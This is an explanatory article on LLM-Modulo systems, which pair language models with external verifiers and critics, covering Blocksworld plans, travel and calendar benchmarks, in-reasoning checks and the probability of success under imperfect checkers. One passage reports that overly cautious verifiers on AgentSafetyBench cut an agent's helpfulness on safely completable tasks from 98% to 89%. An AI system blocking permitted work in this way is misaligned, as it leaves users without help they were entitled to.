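# LLM-Modulo systems: pairing language models with automated verifiers, and when the feedback loop improves output

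## What is an LLM-Modulo system, and why was it proposed?

An LLM-Modulo system pairs a large language model with outside programs that test its answers. The model proposes a candidate, such as a plan or a timetable, and the programs accept it or send it back for another attempt, usually with a description of the error. The system outputs only accepted candidates. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University, which works on automated planning, proposed and named the design. Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, and much of the early evidence comes from that field.

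### An example with four blocks

Blocksworld is the standard toy problem of planning research. Coloured blocks sit on a table or on each other, and a hand moves them one at a time. The hand can lift a block only if the block is "clear", meaning that nothing sits on top of it. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) records an exchange with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. A blue block stood on the table with orange on it, then red, then yellow on top, and GPT-4 had to build a tower with yellow on blue and red on yellow. Its first plan began by lifting red off orange while yellow was still on top of red. A checking program called VAL rejected the plan and reported that step 1 had an unmet precondition: the red block had to be clear.

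The second plan moved yellow out of the way but failed at step 7, where it called for picking up red after putting orange on it. The fourth plan took the old tower apart correctly, but then put red on yellow before lifting yellow onto blue, and VAL reported at step 9 that yellow was not clear. Swapping those last two moves would have solved the problem. The next two plans broke the same rule at the same step, and the seventh ran without error but built the wrong tower.

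This setup has every part of an LLM-Modulo system. GPT-4 is the *generator*, which proposes plans. VAL is the *verifier*, or checker, which only tests the plans it receives. The message sent back to GPT-4 after a rejection is a *backprompt*.

### The tools that do the checking

VAL can check a Blocksworld plan because someone has written the rules of Blocksworld in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998 and is still the common language of planning research. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file lists the kinds of fact that can be true and the available actions, and the task file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, a block can be picked up only if it is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block, and those three facts are no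 longer true. VAL keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. For each action in the plan, it checks the preconditions against the list, then updates the list with the effects. After the last action, it checks the list against the goal.

A verifier is *sound* if every candidate it accepts is correct under its specification. If that specification is wrong, a sound verifier can still accept plans that fail in the real world.

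A *solver* searches for an answer itself. In planning, the solver is called a planner and reads the same PDDL files as VAL. Constraint solvers search for answers to problems such as timetabling, where many variables (which room, which hour) have to obey many rules at once. A solver is *complete* if it finds a solution whenever one exists.

LLM-Modulo takes its name from SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as Microsoft's Z3. An SMT solver is given a logical formula made of statements about numbers or some other subject, and looks for values that make it true. Many SMT solvers divide the work between two components. Given the formula "x > 3, and either x < 2 or y = x + 1", one component treats each statement as simply true or false, ignoring the arithmetic, and picks a setting that satisfies the logic, say x > 3 true and x < 2 true. The other component handles only arithmetic,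 and finds that no number satisfies both. The solver records the conflict and the first component picks again, this time with x < 2 false and y = x + 1 true, which works for x = 4 and y = 5.

Proof assistants do the checking in mathematics. In Lean, the best-known one, a person or a program writes a proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones. The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) certifies the proof on four grounds, two of which concern the theorem's wording: experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that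 statement. The kernel can't check the wording, because it would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

VAL verifies a ten-step Blocksworld plan with ten comparisons and a final check of the goal. Finding the plan means choosing a route through the possible arrangements of the blocks, and ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements. Blocksworld has a shortcut, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, but planning problems in general do not.

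Computer scientists make this precise by asking how the work grows with the size of the problem. Kambhampati notes in *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning* that scheduling is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that always finds a valid schedule in polynomial time, though checking a proposed schedule is quick. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, according to *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), and is believed to be harder still. Even the shortest plan can be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, for example, takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A plan validator is therefore fast relative to the length of the plan, but not necessarily relative to the length of the problem description.

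The gap in difficulty between checking a solution and finding one is not guaranteed, and part of the theory behind it changed recently. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of short clauses. Checking one set of values takes a single pass through the list, but there are $2^n$ sets to try. For more than twenty years researchers used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that does. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that its running time grows roughly as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, and that it does not improve on the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which still need about $2^n$ steps.

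The new algorithm changes little for anyone building a verifier loop. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers every input that fits in a computer. Practical SAT solvers do much better than exhaustive search on many real problems, but they aren't guaranteed to do so on a new one.

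Checking a proof can take far less time than finding one. The Riemann Hypothesis stood open for 167 years, but according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, one independent checker accepted the complete exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80.

### The argument that models cannot plan alone

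Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues made the general case for LLM-Modulo in *Position* (2024), presented at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They started from the claim that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves.

"LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks" bases part of its argument on time. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) after another, and each token takes about as long as the last, whatever the question. In general, no procedure can settle within a fixed time whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, yet a model answers yes or no as fast as it would for a trivial question. The paper concludes that the model is not working the answer out but doing approximate retrieval, which means producing something that resembles answers in its training data. The natural objection is that a model can write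 out its reasoning first and spend more tokens on harder questions. The paper responds in a footnote, saying that such prompting or training changes the nature of the original prompt. The objection needs a fuller response than that, and models that reason at length before answering have made it stronger.

Kambhampati and colleagues apply the same premise to self-checking. Checking a plan is easier than finding one, but they argue that this only helps a system that computes its answers. If a model retrieves them instead, it has no reason to be better at checking plans than at finding them. They therefore wanted the checking done outside the model.

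The evidence came mainly from the 2023 study. Valmeekam and colleagues generated 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and 200 problems in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. VAL checked every plan. Averaged over the domains, about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal, but the rate varied widely by domain. Given a plain-English description and no worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 Blocksworld problems and 15 of the 200 in Logistics. Of 50 people who each received one of the Blocksworld problems, 39 solved it. Training helped less than one might expect. GPT-3, an older model, solved 122 of the 600 Blocksworld problems after the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 other problems with their plans.

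Then the researchers changed the names. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty became "harmony". The rules stayed the same, so the problem is identical for a classical planner, which ignores what the names mean. GPT-4 now solved 1 of 600. With random strings for names it solved none, so the misleading English words cannot be the whole explanation. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised the two scores only to 26 and 12, respectively. Valmeekam and colleagues inferred that the earlier successes came from matching familiar patterns. This seems right to me for the models of that time, but the human volunteers saw only the ordinary version, so the study doesn't show how much the renaming would affect people.

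The 2024 paper repeated the test on newer models and found the same steep drop in accuracy. Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, solved 356 of 600 ordinary problems and none of the renamed ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues thought that many of the researchers who reported that models could plan had confused knowing about plans with making one that works. A model can write a plausible wedding plan because nobody carries it out step by step and discovers a missing step, such as giving the florist a key. In other studies, a person kept prompting the model until the plan was right. Kambhampati and colleagues compared this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face.

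Much stronger models have since been tested this way. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks, while the best classical planner they ran solved 234. With the names scrambled, Gemini solved 231.

### From translator to source of ideas

The 2023 study also found that GPT-4's plans could help a planner, even though most of them were wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's Blocksworld plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a flawed plan and repairs it. LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from these plans, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and about 20 from a random one. The repaired plans were somewhat longer than those LPG built from nothing, and on renamed Blocksworld the advantage over an empty plan disappeared.

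In an LLM-Modulo system, a language model proposes an answer, and a set of critics, some of them verifiers like VAL, tests it and reports any errors back to the model. Kambhampati and colleagues say that SAT Modulo Theories "loosely" inspired the name. The language model takes the place of the SAT solver, which proposes assignments, and the critics take the place of the theory solver, which checks them against rules such as those of arithmetic. But an SMT solver cannot repeat a guess once it has recorded the conflict, whereas GPT-4 failed at the yellow block in step 9 three times in a row. The system's soundness comes from its critics, while its completeness depends on whether the model ever produces a correct answer.

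The established way to combine the two kinds of program used the model only to translate a problem from ordinary language into PDDL or logic, a step called *formalization*, and a solver did the rest. People still build systems this way, and the translation can be accurate. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), six models translated video game testers' informal goals into PDDL, and every model got more than 92% right.

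Kambhampati and colleagues thought that using models only to translate problems for a solver made them "glorified translators". A solver accepts only problems that its input language can express, and it may take too long to search for a solution. Verifiers do not search, and they are easy to combine. A trip planner can have independent critics for the budget and the variety of the sights, while a solver has to handle every constraint at once. The researchers also thought this approach wasted models' broad but unreliable knowledge of almost everything. They wanted to use that knowledge to guess plans, help experts write down which actions exist and what they do, and help users fill in what their requests left out.

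They conceded that where a solver can handle the problem, it may need orders of magnitude less computing than a loop around a language model. Somebody also still has to formalize the problem, because VAL can't check plans reliably without a correct PDDL domain. That work is lighter, though, because a rule that a program can test is often much easier to write than one that a solver can search with.

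The authors saw similar designs in two systems from Google DeepMind. FunSearch looks for new mathematical results by writing programs, and AlphaGeometry proves olympiad geometry theorems. They describe both as systems in which a language model makes proposals and a symbolic program evaluates them. They added that automated programming had always worked this way because it had no ready-made solver for its problems.

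## How does the feedback loop work, step by step?

A single request can illustrate every part of the loop. TravelPlanner is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, in which a model has to build an itinerary from lists of flights, restaurants, sights and rooms. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) built a loop for it and describe a request for a trip for one person from Washington to Myrtle Beach, from 13 to 15 March 2022, with a budget of $1,400. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, a later study by the same group, prints part of the exchange that followed when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received that request.

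### From the request to a candidate

The request is the *problem specification*. TravelPlanner's requests contain everything the planner needs. Real requests are often incomplete, so a language model can first help the user complete them.

A *prompt generator* then adds the instructions, the travel data, the required output format and one or two worked examples. Small changes to the prompt can affect the results. In the later study's calendar task, where the model has to find a meeting time, adding "Think step-by-step" to every prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's score after ten rounds from 61.6% to 68.5%.

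The model's reply is called the *candidate*. For the first day, GPT-4o-mini proposed a 09:19 flight, two attractions, lunch at Exotic India, dinner at Twigly and a night in the "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". Despite its name, the room is listed in Myrtle Beach in the benchmark's data.

Most critics are ordinary programs that can't read free prose, so a *reformulator* converts the candidate into a form they can parse. Each critic may need its own reformulator, because a critic that checks timing needs a timeline, while VAL, the plan checker from the Blocksworld example, needs a list of PDDL actions. Language models convert formats well, so a model can do this job. Gundawar and colleagues had a model rewrite each itinerary as JSON, a text format with named fields such as "lunch" and "accommodation". The later study dropped this step by asking for JSON in the first place.

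### What the critics test

The *format critic* runs first and checks that the JSON is readable and every required field is present. If this check fails, the model receives only the format error, because the other critics would have nothing to check. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this check more often than the newer GPT-4 Turbo, but the loop usually fixed format problems within the first few rounds.

The remaining critics are either hard or soft. A hard critic tests correctness. Examples are VAL, a unit test for a program, and a simulator that runs the plan. For a trip, the hard critics check the itinerary against the user's budget and any wishes about rooms, food and transport. A soft critic judges style or preference, and Kambhampati and colleagues allow a language model to play this role because such judgements carry no guarantee anyway.

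The LLM-Modulo proposal was for the system to return a candidate once all the hard critics accept it, even if soft critics object. The travel loop was stricter. It treated TravelPlanner's "commonsense" rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, as soft (style) critics, but still held back any itinerary that broke one. This prevents trips that repeat the same restaurant every night, but it might leave the user with no itinerary.

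Because each critic tests one thing, a designer can add or remove them separately. Gundawar and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on 180 trip requests with different subsets of the critics. The share of itineraries that met all of the benchmark's constraints was 1.1% with only the format critic, 1.6% with only the hard critics, 2.8% with only the commonsense critics and 5% with the full set. These percentages represent only two to nine trips, so the ranking of the subsets is uncertain, though the full set did best, as expected.

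### The loop and its second round

In outline, the whole procedure is short:

```
prompt = build_prompt(specification, data, examples)
repeat at most BUDGET times:        # 10 for scheduling, 15 for planning
    answer    = model(prompt)
    candidate = reformulate(answer)
    reports   = format_critic(candidate)
    if reports is empty:
        reports = run_all_other_critics(candidate)
    if reports is empty:
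        return candidate
    prompt = meta_controller(specification, answer, reports)
return "no solution found"
```

GPT-4o-mini's first itinerary passed the format critic but failed two other tests. It booked a room for fewer nights than the room's minimum, and the breakfast on day 3 was "invalid or not in the data provided". The *meta-controller* merged these reports into one backprompt. The backprompt reused nearly all of the first prompt, including the travel data, but changed the opening instruction from writing a plan to fixing one. After the travel request, it included the failed itinerary, a numbered list of the two complaints, and an instruction to return the corrected JSON.

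The published exchange stops there. In the second round, the model would have to find a room that accepts a two-night stay and change the breakfast. The backprompt doesn't include the room's minimum stay or specify whether the breakfast was missing from the data or wrong in some other way. The model can look up both because the prompt includes the data again.

Every critic then runs again, including those the first itinerary satisfied, because one repair can cause another fault. A room that takes guests for two nights may cost more and push the trip over $1,400. Gundawar and colleagues noticed this kind of link in their logs, where the critics for total cost, accommodation and invalid information reported faults most often.

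If the rounds run out, the system returns no plan. The scheduling studies allowed ten rounds, partly because of cost, and the group's experiments on planning puzzles allowed fifteen. *SokoBench* (2026) applies the name LLM-Modulo to a pipeline for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse. The model writes the PDDL problem file, a parser checks the file and a classical planner solves the problem. After three failed attempts, the pipeline reports that it could not find a satisfactory solution.

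The same cycle can be used outside travel and planning. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (2026) describes it in program verification, where the steps are called guess, verify and refine. The candidates are statements about a program, such as a condition that stays true each time a program loop repeats. A verification tool tests whether these statements are enough to prove the property of interest. If they aren't, the model revises them using the tool's output, up to a fixed number of rounds.

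### How much to tell the model

The designer can choose how detailed the critics' feedback to the model is. The options Kambhampati and colleagues list are a bare "no, try again", that message with either one error or all the errors pointed out, and a constructive suggestion.

In one of the calendar problems, Michelle, Steven and Jerry need an hour together on a Monday, and the model has proposed 12:00 to 13:00. *Binary feedback* for this task reads "This time doesn't work. Come up with an alternative schedule." A *diagnostic* gives the reason: Jerry is busy between 11:30 and 12:30. This is the only clash, so listing all the errors would be the same as listing the first. The two differ in the Myrtle Beach example, where first-error feedback would have mentioned the room and left the breakfast for a later round.

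A constructive critic would propose a time. The three calendars share only one free hour, from 14:30 to 15:30, so a critic that found it would have solved the problem and left the model nothing to do. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest weaker critics, built from partial planners that may work on a simplified version of the rules. A common simplification in planning is to assume that no action ever makes a fact false, so a block stays clear even after another block lands on it. A plan made under this assumption can suggest useful steps. It may fail under the real rules, but the guarantee still holds because the hard critics test whatever the model produces from the suggestion.

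In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) implemented the first three levels for several puzzles. In graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, first-error feedback names one pair of linked points with the same colour, and all-errors feedback names every such pair. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression worth 24. The researchers left out the third level for this game because the only thing to report is the expression's actual value. More detailed feedback did not reliably help GPT-4.

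Even a correct diagnostic can be hard to use. In another published exchange, a user wanted to visit ten cities in 25 days, and GPT-4o-mini planned a 32-day trip. The critic's message was "Total duration of plan is 41, expected 34". Both numbers are nine too high, apparently because the critic counts each of the nine travel days twice, once for the city the traveller leaves and once for the city they reach. The message leaves this out, and the number 34 appears nowhere in the user's request.

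### What the controller decides

The meta-controller in the travel study just joins all the complaints and adds them to the original prompt. Gundawar and colleagues call this design rudimentary. A better one could make several decisions about the next prompt.

The system could control how much history to keep. The scheduling loop showed the model only its latest failure. The researchers also ran every model at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Under these conditions, a model that replaces plan A with plan B and then goes back to A will probably keep alternating until the budget runs out, because it has no record of having tried both.

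Stechly and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept every earlier attempt in the prompt, along with its feedback. This costs more. Suppose the original prompt has $p$ tokens and each failed attempt with its feedback adds $a$. Over $k$ rounds the model reads

$$kp + a\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

tokens. For fifteen rounds that is $15p + 105a$, compared with $15p + 14a$ when the controller keeps only the latest failure. In travel planning the difference is modest, since the data make $p$ very large. In the Game of 24 the prompt is short and the history soon dominates.

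*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* tests how including the model's earlier wrong answers affects accuracy on the calendar task, using GPT-4o-mini and fifty rounds. Accuracy rose as the controller included more of these answers, up to about ten, and then levelled off. Adding the critics' comments on them made little difference. Surprisingly, removing duplicate answers consistently lowered accuracy. Perhaps seeing the same failure several times makes a model less likely to propose it again, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

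The controller can also remove bad options. If a room requires a seven-night stay and the traveller will be in the city for five, no itinerary with that room can pass, so the controller can delete the room from the data in every later prompt. This gives the loop a little of the memory that an SMT solver has, since the model is unlikely to choose a room it no longer sees. With this filter, GPT-4o completed 65 of the 180 trips, up from 38. GPT-4o-mini gained about one trip on a baseline of 22, which is well within the noise, since the same unfiltered loop completed 27 in the study's main experiment.

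The researchers filtered only on room type, house rules and minimum stay, which is sensible. A room that forbids pets is wrong for a traveller with a dog whatever else the plan contains, but an expensive room may fit the budget if the traveller takes a cheaper flight. A controller that deleted every item in an over-budget plan could rule out the only solution.

When a model keeps making the same kind of proposal, as GPT-4 did in Blocksworld, the controller can prompt it for a different kind. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest a prompt that steers the model towards another part of the space of possible plans, which improves its chances of reaching a correct plan. They note that writing such prompts may require knowledge of the particular problem.

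Finally, the attempts can form a tree instead of a chain. Rather than making one new attempt after each failure, the model proposes several candidates each time, and each one that fails gets its own backprompt and successors. On the calendar task, GPT-4o-mini reached 87.4% with a tree ten levels deep, compared with 61.6% for a chain of ten rounds. The tree also gave the model far more guesses. With just two candidates per prompt, ten levels allow up to 2,046, although the search stops at the first valid answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a tree makes better use of the same number of attempts.

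### Where people come in

People do two jobs in this design, both before the loop starts. Once per domain, an expert corrects the rules that a language model drafted for the critics. In the travel study, a model also listed the kinds of critics the domain needed and wrote usable code for several of them. Once per problem, the user helps complete the specification.

Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the cycle of proposals and corrections. This saves people time, since a hard problem may take many rounds. It also avoids the Clever Hans effect, in which a person who knows the answer unintentionally guides the model to it. Messages from VAL, the plan validator, depend only on the plan and the rules, so they can't pass on a human planner's judgement.

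People can also serve as critics. In planning Mars rover activities, for example, human and automated reviewers each check a proposed plan from their own point of view and declare that they have no objection. A reviewer who can only approve or block a plan is less able to lead the model to the answer than one who suggests the next change.

### Checking the reasoning before it is finished

The basic loop waits for a complete answer before checking it. This is wasteful with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because a mistake near the beginning can spoil thousands of tokens. An agent that books flights or changes customer records may also act on the mistake before anyone checks it. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), including Kambhampati, built a system that runs the verifier while the model is still thinking, a design they call LLM-Process-Modulo.

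A program can't directly check a half-finished chain of thought, so an earlier version of *interwhen* prompted the model to reason in a fixed format. This can restrict how the model approaches a problem. The later version lets the model reason as it likes. At regular intervals (after every 40 paragraph breaks in the puzzle experiments), the system starts a second run of the model from the same text, ends the reasoning in that run, and asks the model for the current state of the solution.

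In a Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 5, 5 and 5, the system has the copy complete a sentence about the expression it has found so far, which takes about 20 tokens. If the copy writes 5 × 5 − 1, the verifier rejects it because it equals 24 but uses only two of the three fives. The system then stops the main run, deletes everything the main run wrote after the copy split off, and inserts a message there. The message is in the first person, as if the model had caught the error itself, and tells it to try a different combination. The main run continues from that point, ideally reaching 5 × (5 − 1/5).

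The main run keeps generating while the copy and the verifier work, so a run without errors loses almost no time. But the system holds any action that would change something in the outside world until the check is complete. If the copy has not yet produced the values that a verifier needs, the verifier returns "unknown" and the main run continues unchanged. After five corrections, the system stops and outputs no solution.

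The loop depends on the copy reporting the state correctly. Bhat and colleagues checked about 12,000 states from their maze task against the true states and found 5 wrong and 15 missing.

The tests used Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The most informative comparison is with a loop that runs the same verifiers only on the finished answer. Both methods had up to four attempts. The percentages in brackets are tokens used, relative to a single attempt.

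| Task | One attempt, no checks | Check the final answer | Check during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 99.5% (106%) | 99.5% (69%) |
| Maze: count turns on a path | 88.5% | 88.8% (100%) | 97.9% (133%) |
| SpatialMap: infer directions between places | 74.7% | 74.8% (100%) | 85.3% (154%) |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 79.2% | 97.4% (145%) | 99.5% (117%) |
| Verina: write Lean code | 56.1% | 64.0% (216%) | 76.5% (226%) |
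| Verina: write Lean specifications | 25.4% | 33.3% (270%) | 42.3% (279%) |

In the Game of 24, the final check is exact because arithmetic determines whether an expression is right. Checking early gives the same accuracy as checking only the final answer but uses fewer tokens, partly because the system tells the model to stop once it has a correct expression. In Maze and SpatialMap, the final answer is one of four letters. The loop that checks only this answer used no more tokens than a single attempt, which suggests that it almost never triggered another. The verifier needs the moves through the maze or the claims about direction, which appear only in the reasoning. So the gain on these two tasks comes mostly from giving the verifier something it can test.

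The researchers also worked out theoretically when interruptions help. They treat reasoning as a series of steps, and at each step the trace either complies with the rules or doesn't. Without a verifier, a compliant trace goes wrong at the next step with probability $\delta$ and a faulty one recovers with probability $\gamma$. In the long run, traces go wrong as often as they recover. If $q$ is the share of compliant steps, then $q\delta = (1-q)\gamma$, which gives $q = \gamma/(\gamma+\delta)$.

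A verifier changes both rates. Let $\beta$ be the chance that it catches a fault and $\phi_{\text{fix}}$ the chance that its feedback repairs one. Let $\beta'$ be the chance that it leaves a compliant step alone, and $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ the chance that a compliant trace survives a false alarm. The probability of recovering becomes

$$b = \beta\phi_{\text{fix}} + (1-\beta)\gamma,$$

and the probability of staying compliant becomes

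$$a = \beta'(1-\delta) + (1-\beta')\phi_{\text{safe}}.$$

Checking then does at least as well as not checking in the long run exactly when $b/(1-a) \ge \gamma/\delta$. A verifier that misses faults but never raises a false alarm can't do harm, as long as its feedback repairs faults at least as often as the model would alone. False alarms can do harm if they lead the model away from correct reasoning. When false alarms are likely, Bhat and colleagues recommend softer feedback, such as "consider this suggestion if appropriate".

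The estimates for two rules in a customer service benchmark were $\delta = 0.45$ and $\gamma = 0$, with a verifier that made no mistakes and feedback that always worked. The formula then predicts long-run compliance of about 0.69 with the verifier and zero without it. Measured compliance rose from 0.62 without the verifier to 1.00 with it. Real conversations are short, so these results can test only the predicted direction of the change, and they cover only two rules.

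The largest gain came on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles requests to a telephone company under a written policy. Qwen3-30B's score rose from 32% to 88%, mostly because of improvements to the rules. Verifiers that a language model wrote from the policy alone raised it to 42%. The team then studied the agent's behaviour on ten training tasks and added rules that the benchmark enforced but the policy had left out or misstated. For example, the policy allowed a customer to add *at most* 2 GB of data, whereas the benchmark required *exactly* 2 GB. These rules raised the score to 71%. A final check, in which a small model lists the actions each request needs and the system confirms that the agent has carried them out, raised it to 88%. The additional verifiers gave the agent new information about the task, so the full gain doesn't measure the effect of checking alone.

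Stronger models gained less on a harder travel-booking benchmark, where the full system raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 17% to 23% and GPT-5.4's from 55% to 57.7%.

The rules can also block too much. In AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid harmful actions, the policy is vague. For example, one rule forbids calling a tool before the agent has the necessary information. The verifiers interpreted such rules cautiously. With the full set of verifiers, Qwen3-30B's safety score rose from 49% to 72%, but its helpfulness on tasks it could have completed safely fell from 98% to 89%.

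## What does the checker guarantee, and can the model be its own checker?

A loop with a sound checker never returns an answer that breaks the checker's specification, though it may return no answer. The system releases a candidate only after every hard critic accepts it, so the answer obeys every rule those critics cover. This holds no matter what generates the candidates. If a program that typed random letters replaced GPT-4, VAL would still pass only valid plans, but it would almost never receive one.

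The system guarantees only what its critics check. With the format critic alone, the travel loop would guarantee readable JSON but nothing about the trip. If the specification is wrong, no checker can make up for it.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* attributes completeness to the model's ability to generate every candidate that might be relevant, which no language model is guaranteed to do. When the loop reports "no solution found", the user can't tell whether no solution exists or the model failed to generate one. A complete planner with enough time can settle the question by searching every possibility.

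Still, no answer is often better than a wrong one. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) compares two systems on calendar requests at about the same cost. o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, got 94% right for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini in a loop of up to 50 rounds got 97% right for $2.48. The loop ended without a meeting time on the other 3% of requests, whereas o1-mini gave wrong answers to the other 6% that look just like its right ones.

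Another way to get completeness is to prove it for a method instead of checking each answer. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a model writes a program meant to solve every problem in a planning domain, along with a Lean proof that the program is complete. For Blocksworld, such a program could start by putting every block on the table. Once Lean accepts the proof, the program can solve further problems in that domain without the model.

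### How much extra attempts help

Suppose the model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the checker makes no mistakes. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.3$, ten attempts succeed 97% of the time.

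Researchers usually know only a model's average success rate over many problems, and putting that average into the formula gives a forecast that is too high. On a benchmark where $p = 0.3$ for half the problems and $p = 0$ for the rest, ten attempts solve 97% of the first half and none of the second, about 49% overall. The average $p$ is 0.15, for which the formula predicts 80%. After 25 attempts it predicts 98%, while the real figure is about 50%. The formula always overestimates when problems differ in difficulty, because extra attempts are wasted on easy problems that are already solved and do little for hard ones.

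GPT-4's results flatten in the same way. In Stechly and colleagues' study, it solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems on the first attempt. If every problem had $p = 0.4$, fifteen attempts would have solved 99.95% of them. But with VAL picking out any correct plan, fifteen attempts solved 68%.

Real benchmarks have a spread of difficulties rather than two kinds of problem. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives what happens when the density of problems with success chance $p$ behaves like $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$ near zero. After many attempts, the unsolved share is approximately

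$$1-\text{pass@}k \approx c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is a constant for any given $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this pattern for Pythia, a family of open models, on 128 competition mathematics problems. On each single problem the failure rate fell exponentially, as the first formula predicts, but the average over all the problems fell much more slowly, as a power of $k$.

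These formulas describe resampling, where the prompt stays the same and the model samples at random. A backprompt that shows the model its last failure can raise or lower $p$ from round to round. At temperature 0, extra attempts with an unchanged prompt help very little.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Let $a$ be the false-accept rate, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and $b$ the false-reject rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. An attempt is correct and gets through with probability $p(1-b)$. It is wrong and gets through with probability $(1-p)a$. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

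$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}.$$

A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer ($a = 0$), so every answer it accepts is correct, however weak the model is and however many correct ones it rejects. False rejections use up attempts, and in the worst case they leave the user with no answer. When $a$ is above zero, the share of accepted answers that are correct depends heavily on $p$, the chance that the model is right. If the model is right 2% of the time, and the checker catches 95% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one, only 29% of accepted answers are correct.

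The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. On any one problem, more attempts make the loop more likely to return an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right. If the model can't solve the problem, more attempts only raise the chance of returning a wrong answer. With $a = 0.05$ and $p = 0$, the loop returns a wrong answer 54% of the time within 15 attempts and 92% of the time within 50. With a sound checker, it would return nothing.

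*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as this share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solving model's accuracy on a single attempt. The paper tested the measure on 144 solver-checker pairings of 12 models, resampling until the checker accepted an answer. Verifier gain predicted the measured improvement, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

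Equivalently, the checker's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $(1-b)/a$, the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that approval gives no information about whether the answer is right.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly and colleagues used GPT-4 to both propose and check answers. It judged each answer in a separate query and, if it found a fault, wrote a critique for the next prompt. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds on 100 problems of each type, including Mystery Blocksworld, the version of Blocksworld with misleading names.

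| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Wrong answers it accepts | Correct answers it rejects | Accepted answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 10.4% | 20.7% | 29% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 6.5% | 95.8% | 11% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 75% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 0.5% | 97.1% | 19% |

The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt score and the two error rates. This assumes that the error rates are the same for the loop's own candidates, which may not be true. Stechly and colleagues measured the rates on a separate set, which for graph colouring had 500 proposed answers, 118 of them correct. The Mystery Blocksworld figure is based on only five acceptances, so it means very little.

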